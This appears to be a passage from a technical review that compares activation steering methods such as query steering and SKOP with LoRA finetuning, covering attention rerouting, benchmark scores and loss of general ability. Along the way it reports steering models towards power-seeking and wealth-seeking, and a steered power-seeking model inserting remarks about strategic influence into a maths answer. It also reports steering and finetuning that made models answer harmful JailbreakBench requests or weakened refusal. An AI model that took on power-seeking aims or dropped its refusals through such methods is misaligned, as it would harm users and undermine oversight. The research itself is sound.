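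The head then converts the logits into proportions with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. If steering raised every logit by the same amount, all the exponentials would grow by the same factor and the proportions would stay as they were. Attention therefore moves only when the shifts differ between tokens. For two tokens j and m, the difference is

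(λ/√d)⟨r, k_j − k_m⟩

Suppose an attention head attends to three tokens in an arithmetic problem about a $15 pizza delivery: "15", "delivery" and a comma. For simplicity, we set d to 16, so the shift at λ = 4 is ⟨r, k_j⟩.

| Token | ⟨r, k⟩ | Logit, unsteered | Attention, unsteered | Logit, λ = 4 | Attention, λ = 4 | Logit, λ = 8 | Attention, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15" | −1 | 3 | 84.4% | 2 | 50.6% | 1 | 15.5% |
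| "delivery" | 0.5 | 1 | 11.4% | 1.5 | 30.7% | 2 | 42.2% |
| comma | 1 | 0 | 4.2% | 1 | 18.6% | 2 | 42.2% |

The price still gets the most attention at λ = 4, but at λ = 8 the head mostly passes on information from the other two tokens, and the price has little influence on its output.

Luo and colleagues call this attention rerouting, and they found mistakes consistent with it when they steered Llama towards power-seeking and gave it 100 GSM8K problems. One problem asked for the total cost of a $15 pizza delivery plus a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was not provided. At λ = 5, 11 of the 100 answers wrongly claimed that information was missing, and accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. Those 11 answers explain at most half of the fall, so the model must also have made other kinds of mistakes.

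Luo and colleagues also measured the rerouting directly. On general tasks with about 250 tokens of context, 80% of a typical head's attention goes to fewer than 30 tokens, which they call the focus set. They call the remaining tokens the tail. With power-seeking steering at λ = 4, the focus set's share of attention dropped by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10%, counting each head at each step of writing the answer as one case.

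Rerouting should most hurt tasks that depend on a single detail in a long text. In one test, Llama had to find a fact hidden in up to 16,000 tokens of other text while a query vector steered it to put its answers in quotation marks. It found the fact 99.5% of the time at 2,000 tokens but did much worse beyond 4,000. The steering also weakened as the text got longer, and at 16,000 tokens Llama used quotation marks less than half as often as in short texts.

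Query steering influences the model only through rerouting. When Luo and colleagues removed nearly all of the rerouting, general ability recovered but the gain in truthfulness disappeared.

Their account covers steering in the queries, and steering elsewhere may work differently. A vector added to the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined vectors that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. Freezing the attention proportions at their unsteered levels barely affected the steering. Removing the vector's effect on the values, or its direct effect on the MLPs, changed the success rate of harmful requests by at least 45%. But that experiment measured only the target behaviour, so rerouting of attention could still cause some of the damage that residual-stream steering does to other abilities.

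### What SKOP removes

SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections) takes an ordinary query-steering vector and removes the part most likely to pull attention from the focus set to the tail.

First, Luo and colleagues run the unsteered model on general examples and record the keys. For pairs of one focus token and one tail token, they compute the difference between the keys, Δk, and average its product with itself:

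Σ = average of ΔkΔkᵀ

This matrix predicts how much a steering vector will disturb the gap between focus and tail logits. The expected squared change is

(λ²/d) rᵀΣr

The eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which focus and tail keys differ most. SKOP takes as many of them as it needs to cover 90% of the total, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the matching part of r:

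r' = r − UUᵀr

On Gemma-9B-IT, a Google model similar in size to the Llama model, this removes 44 of the 256 directions in a head's query space. SKOP applies the correction only to the 20% of heads with the largest rᵀΣr/‖r‖², which Luo and colleagues call risk heads, and uses the original vector for the rest.

In the pizza example, "15" is the whole focus set because it has more than 80% of the attention. Removing both focus–tail differences from r would make the three shifts equal and return attention to its original proportions. But it would also stop attention from moving between "delivery" and the comma, since the difference between their keys is one focus–tail difference minus the other. The same holds for any number of tokens, so a vector at right angles to every focus–tail difference can't steer at all. SKOP can still steer because it keeps the weaker directions and doesn't touch 80%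 of the heads.

Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with simpler ways of protecting the risk heads, all at λ = 4. Utility in this table is the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K:

| Where the model is steered | TruthfulQA | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Every head | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Risk heads only | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| All except the risk heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Every head, with shorter vectors in the risk heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
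| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

In the fourth row, the vectors in the risk heads are as long as SKOP's but keep their original direction. Utility is 26 points lower than with SKOP, which is good evidence that SKOP helps by removing particular directions and not just by weakening the steering.

Leaving the risk heads unsteered is simpler than SKOP and provides much of the same benefit. It keeps most of the utility and achieves about two thirds of SKOP's gain in truthfulness over the unsteered model, which scores 46.1 on TruthfulQA. Oddly, SKOP has higher utility than this version, even though it does the same things and also steers the risk heads. Rerouting alone wouldn't explain that. The GSM8K score comes from only 100 problems, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

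SKOP also produces the behaviour on questions where a user wouldn't want it. On the pizza problem, the power-seeking SKOP model correctly answered $18, then added that precise financial transactions were a step towards strategic influence and wealth. This response counts as a success on GSM8K, but a student using the model for homework might not consider it one.

### The results for different numbers of examples

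To compare steering with LoRA, Luo and colleagues again tested truthfulness, using their version of TruthfulQA, which has 791 questions, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o judged whether each was both true and informative, so a model couldn't score well by avoiding the question.

The utility average includes 100 problems from GSM8K. It also includes IFBench, an instruction-following test of 300 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count.

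The experiments varied N, the number of examples used to compute the steering vector or to train LoRA. The LoRA adapter was applied to the query and key matrices of every layer with rank 16 and α = 32, and had about 6.8 million trained parameters. A full set of query-steering vectors has 131,072 numbers, or 128 for each of the 1,024 heads.

As N increased:

- LoRA's utility fell steadily.
- SKOP's utility stayed stable, close to that of the unsteered model.
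- SKOP was about as truthful as plain query steering at every N, and much more truthful than LoRA.

Luo and colleagues show these results in a graph but don't list the values of N or the scores at each one in the text. They describe the range of N as typical of the small datasets used for steering. If all the examples came from TruthfulQA, N can't have been above about 1,600, even counting the right and wrong answers separately. So the LoRA models lost general ability with far less data than in Biderman's experiments, where the smallest instruction run used about 110,000 examples.

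The paper's description of the graph covers plain steering's truthfulness but not its utility, so the finding of stable utility applies only to SKOP. It is reasonable to expect plain steering's utility to stay near its much lower level as N grows, but the written results don't establish this.

### Plain steering did more damage than LoRA

The main comparison in the paper gives exact scores on two models, without varying N. Luo and colleagues tested several other steering methods besides SKOP and plain query steering:

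- Contrastive activation addition is the residual-stream method of Panickssery and colleagues.
- Attention-input steering adds a vector just before the model computes queries, keys and values.
- Angular steering rotates the activations towards the target direction, and only when they already point partly that way.
- CAST adds its vector only when the input resembles a chosen kind of context.
- SADI scales the vector according to the activations on each input.

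The utility columns below average the four benchmarks. Luo and colleagues repeated these tests while steering towards truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, and averaged the results. (Elsewhere they give the same Llama averages for truthfulness alone, so it isn't clear which of the two the figures describe.)

| Method | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: utility | Llama: GSM8K | Gemma: TruthfulQA | Gemma: utility | Gemma: GSM8K |
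|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 59.6 | 75.2 | 67.5 | 57.0 | 79.0 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 70.8 | 33.9 | 35.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 79.3 | 21.7 | 16.8 |
| Attention-input steering | 81.6 | 16.9 | 10.2 | 90.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Plain query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 | 75.7 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| Angular steering | 56.9 | 49.7 | 60.5 | 68.1 | 45.8 | 58.2 |
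| CAST | 58.2 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 69.4 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| SADI | 75.9 | 45.4 | 58.6 | 77.4 | 41.8 | 55.1 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 66.4 |

Plain query steering cut Llama's utility from 59.6 to 26.6, while LoRA cut it to 34.2. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 79.0 to 35.5 with LoRA and to 16.8 with contrastive activation addition. But steering produced much more truthful models. Luo and colleagues chose λ for the best score on the target behaviour and ignored utility, so a weaker setting would have done less damage.

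On both models, SKOP preserved far more general ability than LoRA and was also more truthful, though Llama still lost 8.6 points on GSM8K with SKOP. SADI scored 10 points higher than SKOP on TruthfulQA with Llama but 10 points lower on utility, a trade-off some developers would prefer.

Some of the lost utility probably comes from a failure to give usable answers, as with LoRA in PEFT-Arena. Llama scored 15.8% on ARC-Challenge with attention-input steering, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

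On Llama, LoRA gained 9 points of truthfulness but lost 46 points on GSM8K. The size of this loss is surprising because Biderman's LoRA models showed no visible loss after a full pass over the coding tasks, though the benchmarks were different. The style of the training data may be one cause. Answers to TruthfulQA questions tend to be a single sentence, and a model that learns to reply in one sentence may stop writing out its working on arithmetic problems. This wouldn't explain why HellaSwag fell from 70.5 to 52.6, since that test only requires choosing an ending. An unsuitable learning rate or too many epochs could have lowered all the scores.

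LoRA also did worse than steering in a separate test that didn't need the GPT-4o judge, so the judge alone doesn't explain LoRA's weak truthfulness. In this test, the models chose between the right and wrong answer by letter. LoRA raised Llama's accuracy from 72.0% to 75.0%, while plain query steering raised it to 84.4% and SKOP to 84.2%. The steering vectors for this test came from examples in the same lettered format, which may have helped steering.

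### Why more examples could affect LoRA and steering differently

The curves may differ because extra examples only refine a steering vector, whereas they can keep changing LoRA's weights. This explanation is plausible, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

The mathematics of averaging shows what should happen to the vector. Each pair of examples gives a difference that consists of the true direction v plus noise. If the pairs are independent and the noise in one pair has a typical length σ, then the noise in the average of N pairs has a typical length of

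σ/√N

In a space with many dimensions, this noise is nearly at right angles to v. The average therefore has a length of about √(‖v‖² + σ²/N), and its cosine similarity with v is ‖v‖ divided by that length. Suppose the noise in a single pair is ten times as long as v:

| Pairs | Cosine similarity with v | Length, compared with v |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
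| 1,600 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The steering vector changes a lot when the number of pairs N grows from 25 to 100, and much less when it grows from 400 to 1,600. With λ fixed, the total change to the activations gets slightly smaller as N grows, because the noise averages out.

Experiments show roughly this pattern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from subsets of 500 pairs with the vector built from all 500. Similarity generally rose with subset size, faster on some datasets than on others. The test overstates convergence because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs, so similarity must reach 1 when a subset includes all of them. *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning, also found quickly diminishing returns. A vector meant to make a model sound more expert gained most of its effect from the first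 20 to 50 pairs according to the paper's text, but from the first 100 to 150 according to a graph caption.

In practice, the best λ depends partly on N. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested vectors at a range of strengths, including one that gave the model a vegan persona. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the strength rose and could be applied at higher strengths before the text became incoherent. The raw differences also shrank as the number of examples grew, as in the table above. A researcher who retunes λ at each N may therefore choose a stronger setting with more data, which could reduce the model's general ability.

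To isolate the effect of N, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) chooses each method's strength once, using all 144 labelled examples per concept, and keeps it fixed when rebuilding the vector from 6, 12, 36 or 72 examples. Luo and colleagues chose λ separately for each behaviour but don't say whether they rechose it at each N.

LoRA has no equivalent of a fixed λ, because training can keep enlarging BA. If Luo and colleagues kept the number of epochs and the batch size the same, larger training sets also meant more training steps. If they kept the number of steps the same, longer training can't be the explanation, and something about the extra examples would have to be responsible.

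LoRA could also cause attention rerouting. Luo and colleagues put the adapter on the query and key matrices, so it changes the same logits as query steering does. If training changes a query by Δq and a token's key by Δk_j, that token's logit changes by

(⟨Δq, k_j⟩ + ⟨q, Δk_j⟩ + ⟨Δq, Δk_j⟩)/√d

All three terms can differ between tokens and grow during training. Query steering has only the first term, with Δq fixed at λr. Published measurements of rerouting cover plain steering and SKOP but not LoRA, so it isn't known whether rerouting is how LoRA lost its utility.

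There is more direct evidence that the damage can build up as an adapter grows. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed an intruder dimension through a training run and found that its singular value kept rising, so it became one of the matrix's stronger directions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for when an intruder should first appear in a layer:

s* = θ/(γσ₁(BA))

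Here s multiplies the adapter's update (s = 1 in normal use), and s* is the value of s at which the intruder appears. γ is the usual scaling factor α/r, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. θ comes from the singular values of the original matrix, so it doesn't depend on the training data. As training increases σ₁(BA), s* falls. Once s* drops below 1, the layer should have an intruder in normal use.

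Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters, mostly for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. Giving every layer the adapter's median measured threshold did slightly better, but the formula needs no measurements of the finetuned model and can also rank the layers.

Forgetting began near the median threshold, which was 1.74 for a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B. With this adapter, the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 6.3 at half strength to 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times normal strength. Across 16 adapters, the median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times the original model's.

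If more data keeps enlarging BA, more layers could cross their thresholds and general ability would fall gradually, which would fit the steady decline in LoRA's utility. But Xie and Alanwar scaled finished adapters up and down and didn't train on more data. Their results also make it harder to explain why Luo's adapters did so much damage. Two of their rank-16 adapters, on Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, were still far below their median thresholds after 1,000 steps and barely raised perplexity at normal strength. Luo's adapters had the same rank and α and probably trained for fewer steps, unless they made many passes over the data. A much higher learning rate could explain the difference, as could a kind of damage unrelated to intruders.

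### Limits of the comparison

The curves for different values of N come from one model, one target behaviour and one LoRA configuration. The Gemma results show that LoRA can also reduce utility on a second model, but they don't show that the loss grows with the number of examples. Luo and colleagues say they include LoRA as a reference point, not as an exhaustive comparison with finetuning.

The most serious gap is that they don't report LoRA's learning rate or number of epochs. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate can change LoRA's forgetting about twelvefold, so a well-tuned adapter might have lost much less utility on TruthfulQA, perhaps with an almost flat curve. Without the number of epochs and the batch size, readers also can't work out how many update steps each value of N involved.

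Luo and colleagues searched for the best λ for steering but describe the LoRA settings only as standard. They applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which usually learns less well than applying it to the MLP as well. This may have lowered LoRA's truthfulness score, though its effect on forgetting is less clear. Scaling the adapter down after training, as Huang and colleagues did, might have recovered some of the lost utility.

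The small GSM8K sample matters less. With 100 problems and a score near 29%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, which adds only about 1 point of error to the four-benchmark average. This error could obscure differences between neighbouring values of N, but it is much smaller than the 25 points of utility that LoRA lost in the main comparison.

SKOP also used data that LoRA didn't have. To find the directions to remove, Luo and colleagues used up to 4,000 general examples, with 1,000 each from GSM8K, a set of instructions, a test of physical common sense and a set of reading-comprehension questions. These examples don't count towards N, and a quarter of them come from one of the benchmarks used to measure utility.

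The overlap with GSM8K isn't the main reason SKOP works. Luo and colleagues repeated the calibration using 4,000 examples from a single source each time:

| Calibration examples | TruthfulQA | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Instructions | 63.8 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Physical common sense | 64.5 | 47.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| None (plain query steering) | 66.1 | 26.6 |

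Even reading comprehension, the worst source, recovered about half of the utility that plain steering lost. With the mixed set, 250 examples gave much better utility than plain steering, and utility improved little after about 1,000. SKOP therefore needs only a little general data, and the data doesn't have to match the tests.

Luo and colleagues could have mixed the same examples into LoRA's training data as replay, but they didn't try this, so only the steering method in their comparison uses information about general tasks.

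## Other experiments that pit steering against finetuning

Other experiments give mixed support to Luo and colleagues' finding that steering changes the target behaviour more than LoRA does. Most measure only success on the target behaviour, and none tests whether LoRA loses more general ability as the number of examples grows. Hsu and colleagues also measured damage to other tasks, but only for models trained on 10 completions, and the least damaging method varied with the target behaviour.

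### An early comparison on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with full finetuning in 2023. They trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch, using the same two-option questions that produced their steering vectors (290 to 1,000 per behaviour). One model learned the answers that showed the behaviour, and another learned the opposite answers. GPT-4 then read free-form answers to 50 prompts and rated out of 10 how strongly they displayed the behaviour:

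| Behaviour | Original | Steered | Finetuned | Finetuned and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

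(The paper's name for the shutdown behaviour is "survival instinct", although a score of 10 means full acceptance.)

Finetuning had a larger effect than steering on five of the seven behaviours. The steering multiplier was only 1, so a larger multiplier might have removed some of the difference.

The best-known result concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Training on sycophantic answers lowered the model's sycophancy score on open-ended questions to zero, while steering raised it slightly. Panickssery and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. But the training hadn't worked on multiple-choice questions either. The finetuned model chose the sycophantic option on only 44% of held-out questions, and its average probability for that option fell from 0.69 to 0.48. Poor training settings may explain this, since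 the researchers did not tune the learning rate or the number of epochs.

Steering was inconsistent on sycophancy too. It lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the free-form score. The paper also reports that steering generalised to open-ended answers in all cases, which seems to conflict with the unchanged score for refusal.

The paper measures retention of general capabilities only for steering, so we can't tell whether steering or finetuning preserves more of them. On a sample of 570 MMLU questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors at multipliers of 1 and −1.

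### Learning how strongly to steer

Hsu and colleagues replace the fixed strength λ with one that the model computes from the current activation:

h' = h + (c·h + b)v

The steering vector v stays fixed. Each layer has its own vector c and number b, which training adjusts to make the desired completions more likely. If c is zero, this is ordinary steering with strength b. Otherwise the strength can vary between tokens and even switch sign. In one test, a model wrote negative and positive versions of the same text in a single answer, which no fixed strength could make it do.

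This method is similar to LoRA because the term (c·h)v is a rank-1 update with A = c and B = v, applied to the residual stream. The main difference is that LoRA also learns B, whereas this method takes the output direction v from labelled prompts before training starts.

They tested it on 11 tasks with four models. In most tasks, the model had to do something it hadn't been told to do, such as solve a programming problem in C++ when the prompt didn't specify a language, or reason step by step when told to give only the answer. They used a classifier called a Recursive Feature Machine to extract the steering vectors from labelled prompts, which worked somewhat better than simply taking the mean difference. They applied rank-1 LoRA only to the last MLP matrix in each layer. They also tested ReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations.

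These are the average scores on 10 of the tasks, after training on 10 completions per task:

| Model | Steering, learned strength | Steering, fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 74.6 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3 | 52.5 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

LoRA beat fixed-strength steering on all four models, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. Steering with a learned strength beat LoRA on three of the four, though by less than a point on Llama-3.1-8B. Learning the strength helped most on complex tasks, raising the average score for step-by-step arithmetic from 42% to 76% but barely changing the score for making film reviews positive. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt also worked well, averaging 86.8% on Qwen.

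The training settings may have limited LoRA's performance. All the trained methods used the same learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, apart from a separate rate for b, and ran for at most eight epochs. With 10 training examples and a batch size of 10, that allows at most eight update steps.

The table leaves out the eleventh task, JailbreakBench, which aims to make the model answer harmful requests. Learned-strength steering succeeded on 65% to 88% of these requests, and LoRA on at most 2%. The training completions contain only the beginning of a compliant answer, so LoRA probably learned to write an opening line and stop.

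### Damage to other tasks

Hsu and colleagues then steered or finetuned each model towards one task and tested it on all 11, this time with prompts that asked for each task directly. Their published averages include the target task, which can hide losses elsewhere. Averaging their scores over the other ten tasks gives these changes from the original model, in percentage points:

| Target | Qwen 7B: learned | Qwen 7B: fixed | Qwen 7B: LoRA | Llama 8B: learned | Llama 8B: fixed | Llama 8B: LoRA |
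|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic | +1.4 | −1.4 | −4.2 | −6.2 | −11.8 | −2.0 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −15.5 | −4.3 | −20.1 | −12.8 | −18.0 | −29.5 |
| Answering harmful requests | −9.5 | −16.0 | −61.5 | −27.7 | −4.2 | −73.1 |

LoRA did by far the most damage when the target was answering harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B lost 97 points on following ordinary instructions and 88 on arithmetic. The model may have learned to stop after an opening line, which would make it fail almost any task, so these figures are weak evidence about LoRA trained on complete answers. Learned-strength steering did less damage when trained on the same flawed data, perhaps because it could only move the activations along a fixed direction. Fixed-strength steering never trained on the completions, and a search set its strength by grading the model's own answers.

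When the target was arithmetic, LoRA did the least damage of the three methods on all three Llama models. This is direct evidence against a general rule that steering preserves more ability than LoRA.

Some of the losses are part of the intended change. A model trained to refuse toxic requests may reasonably decline to summarise an adult story, and a model trained to answer harmful requests will refuse fewer toxic ones. But fixed-strength steering towards refusal also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's translation score by 91 points, which the intended change doesn't justify.

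Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 8 made little difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over all 11 tasks went from −2.7 to −2.3 for arithmetic and from −67.2 to −68.8 for harmful requests. The rank-8 runs also used a lower learning rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

### More completions

The closest that Hsu and colleagues come to Luo and colleagues' experiment is a comparison of 10, 100 and 450 completions per task. These scores average all 11 tasks, including JailbreakBench:

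| Model | Learned strength: 10 | 100 | 450 | LoRA: 10 | 100 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 75.5 | 68.7 |

Steering's large lead at 10 completions mostly disappeared at 100, where LoRA was ahead on two of the four models. The steering vectors stayed the same, and the extra completions only changed their learned strengths. There are no results for fixed-strength steering with more completions because searching for the best strength becomes too slow.

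LoRA's score then fell on every model as the training data grew from 100 to 450 completions. On the two smaller Llama models it fell by 5 to 7 points, well beyond the variation of about 1 point between random seeds at 10 completions. More data made LoRA worse at the tasks it was trained on, even though the group kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. With batches of 10, the maximum number of update steps also rose from 80 to 360, so a learning rate that worked for a short run may have been too high for a longer one.

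This experiment measures only success on the target. The researchers did not repeat the tests on other tasks with 100 or 450 completions, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the fall in general ability that Luo and colleagues saw as N grew.

### AxBench: prompting first, finetuning second

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a much larger set of behaviours and found that steering mostly did worse than finetuning. They tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering each at two layers with 500 concepts per layer. A concept could be a subject such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model had to work into its answers to unrelated instructions.

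Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, and the model under test wrote the others. Full finetuning needed only the 72 examples with the concept. For each concept, the group sampled 10 instructions, picked the best steering strength on five of them and scored the method on the other five.

A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

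score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Steering that inserts the concept but ruins the answer therefore scores zero.

Prompting performed best, followed by finetuning, and most steering methods, including the mean difference, did much worse. The one competitive steering method, ReFT-r1, learns its direction by gradient descent on the written responses, much as finetuning does. Mean differences were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that identifies a concept reliably may still steer poorly.

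Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between AxBench's results and those of Luo and colleagues, whose plain steering vectors beat LoRA on truthfulness but did more damage elsewhere. Their TruthfulQA score doesn't include that damage, whereas AxBench would penalise whatever damage showed up in the answer. But AxBench doesn't test retention, so a steered model could score well by writing fluent, relevant answers about a bridge even if it had lost much of its ability to do arithmetic.

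Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the ranking. They defend sparse autoencoders, which had done badly in AxBench. These networks break activations down into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen matched the directions to concepts using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each. On Gemma-2-9B, steering then came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA but remained below prompting.

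This comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches at a time, after filtering out directions that seemed unlikely to steer well, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. They also use the AxBench grades, which measure success and answer quality but not retention.

### How different are the two methods?

A LoRA update can always be written as a change to activations. It adds BAx to the output of a weight matrix, while steering adds λv, so the two would be identical if BAx were the same for every x.

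Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the comparison to a whole MLP. In a simple MLP, the output is W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Small changes to the weights alter the output by approximately

ΔW₂φ(W₁h) + W₂[φ'(W₁h) ⊙ (ΔW₁h)]

where φ' is the slope of φ and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Steering the input by Δh alters the output by approximately

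W₂[φ'(W₁h) ⊙ (W₁Δh)]

The bracketed parts match if W₁Δh equals ΔW₁h. The steering formula has no counterpart to the ΔW₂ term, but a vector added after the MLP can supply it. Adila and colleagues recommend steering even later, at the end of the layer, because the MLP accounts for only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output. The rest comes from the residual stream and attention.

These formulas hold only for small changes. Even then, steering at the end of a layer and changing the MLP's weights have different effects. Suppose the layer outputs x + F(x), where F is the MLP. Rescaling the MLP's output weights gives x + αF(x), while rescaling the whole output by steering gives β(x + F(x)). Only the two together can produce an arbitrary mixture of x and F(x).

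In their experiments, "steering" mostly means a small trained adapter whose output depends on the input, so it resembles LoRA more than a mean-difference vector. Averaged over six reasoning tasks, this adapter beat LoRA by 2.0 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.0 on Gemma-3-1B, but trailed it by 1.7 on Qwen3-4B. They also trained constant vectors, which scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full finetuning across four models. When they trained LoRA and the activation adapter together, both began by learning nearly the same directions, which supports the idea that the two methods are closely related. The group measured accuracy only on the target tasks and says it did not comprehensively study broader side effects.

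### LoRA adapters that act like steering vectors

In some cases, ordinary LoRA training seems to produce a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, finetuned Gemma 3 12B on data with a hidden theme. In one task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options, although the training data never labelled any option as risky. It then described itself as a risk-taker when asked about itself.

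LoRA on the MLP of a single layer was enough to produce this. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector the adapter added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding almost the same direction, or its opposite, to both texts.

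They then removed the adapter and added the average of its vectors as a constant. This reproduced some of the learned behaviour, though less reliably. Constant vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the tasks where LoRA had succeeded.

A constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Adding a vector at the last token achieved this, apparently by changing the queries so that the model attended to the trigger if it was there. The effect disappeared when the group restored the original queries in every layer. Query steering works through the same mechanism, and Luo and colleagues found that this mechanism also causes its damage.

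These adapters are relevant to forgetting because LoRA also affected text unrelated to its target task. It shifted the model's activations on a passage about a naval battle in the same direction as on its training data. The shift on unrelated text may have been weaker, though, because the comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores length. The evidence on direction also comes from adapters in one layer and from only two passages. The group tested how the learned behaviour generalised, but not whether general abilities survived.

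LoRA can act like a steering vector while learning a different direction from the one used for steering. Hsu and colleagues compared the directions LoRA learned with those they had extracted from labelled prompts and found average cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.05, not much above what two random directions would give. Wang and colleagues found that their trained vectors had little in common with the obvious choice of vector, and that retraining with a new random seed gave a different one. Apparently, many directions can produce the same behaviour, and they may differ in how much harm they do elsewhere.

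### Trained vectors on mathematics

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, asked how far constant vectors could go on a harder skill. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer and compared the result with rank-4 LoRA and full finetuning. These are the GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K:

| Model | Original | Steering vectors | LoRA | Full finetuning |
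|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

They also trained on MATH, a harder set of problems, and tested every model on both sets. LoRA beat steering in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Its average lead across all 16 was 2.2 points, and its largest was 7.3. Steering's deficit is small for a method that trains about 131,000 parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model.

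Much of the improvement in the two models that started near zero probably came from learning to present an answer, because neither had been instruction-tuned and an answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command. The instruction-tuned Llama model is a better guide, and steering added 21 points to its score, slightly beating LoRA. Sinii and colleagues tested only mathematics, so they did not measure how well the models retained other abilities.

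One of the main reasons to expect steering to stay stable as data grows is also weaker for trained vectors. Unlike a mean difference, a trained vector changes at every update step and can keep getting longer, just as LoRA's update BA can. If LoRA erodes general ability because of prolonged training, trained steering vectors could do the same. An experiment could check this by measuring general ability as the training set grows, for both trained and averaged vectors.

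## What steering costs in general ability as its strength rises

A mean-difference vector stays fixed once computed, so the damage from steering depends mostly on the strength λ. Weak steering usually reduces general ability only slightly and can even raise some benchmark scores, but the losses grow as λ rises. Developers can limit these losses by considering them when choosing λ, but this protects only the abilities they test.

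### The shape of the curve

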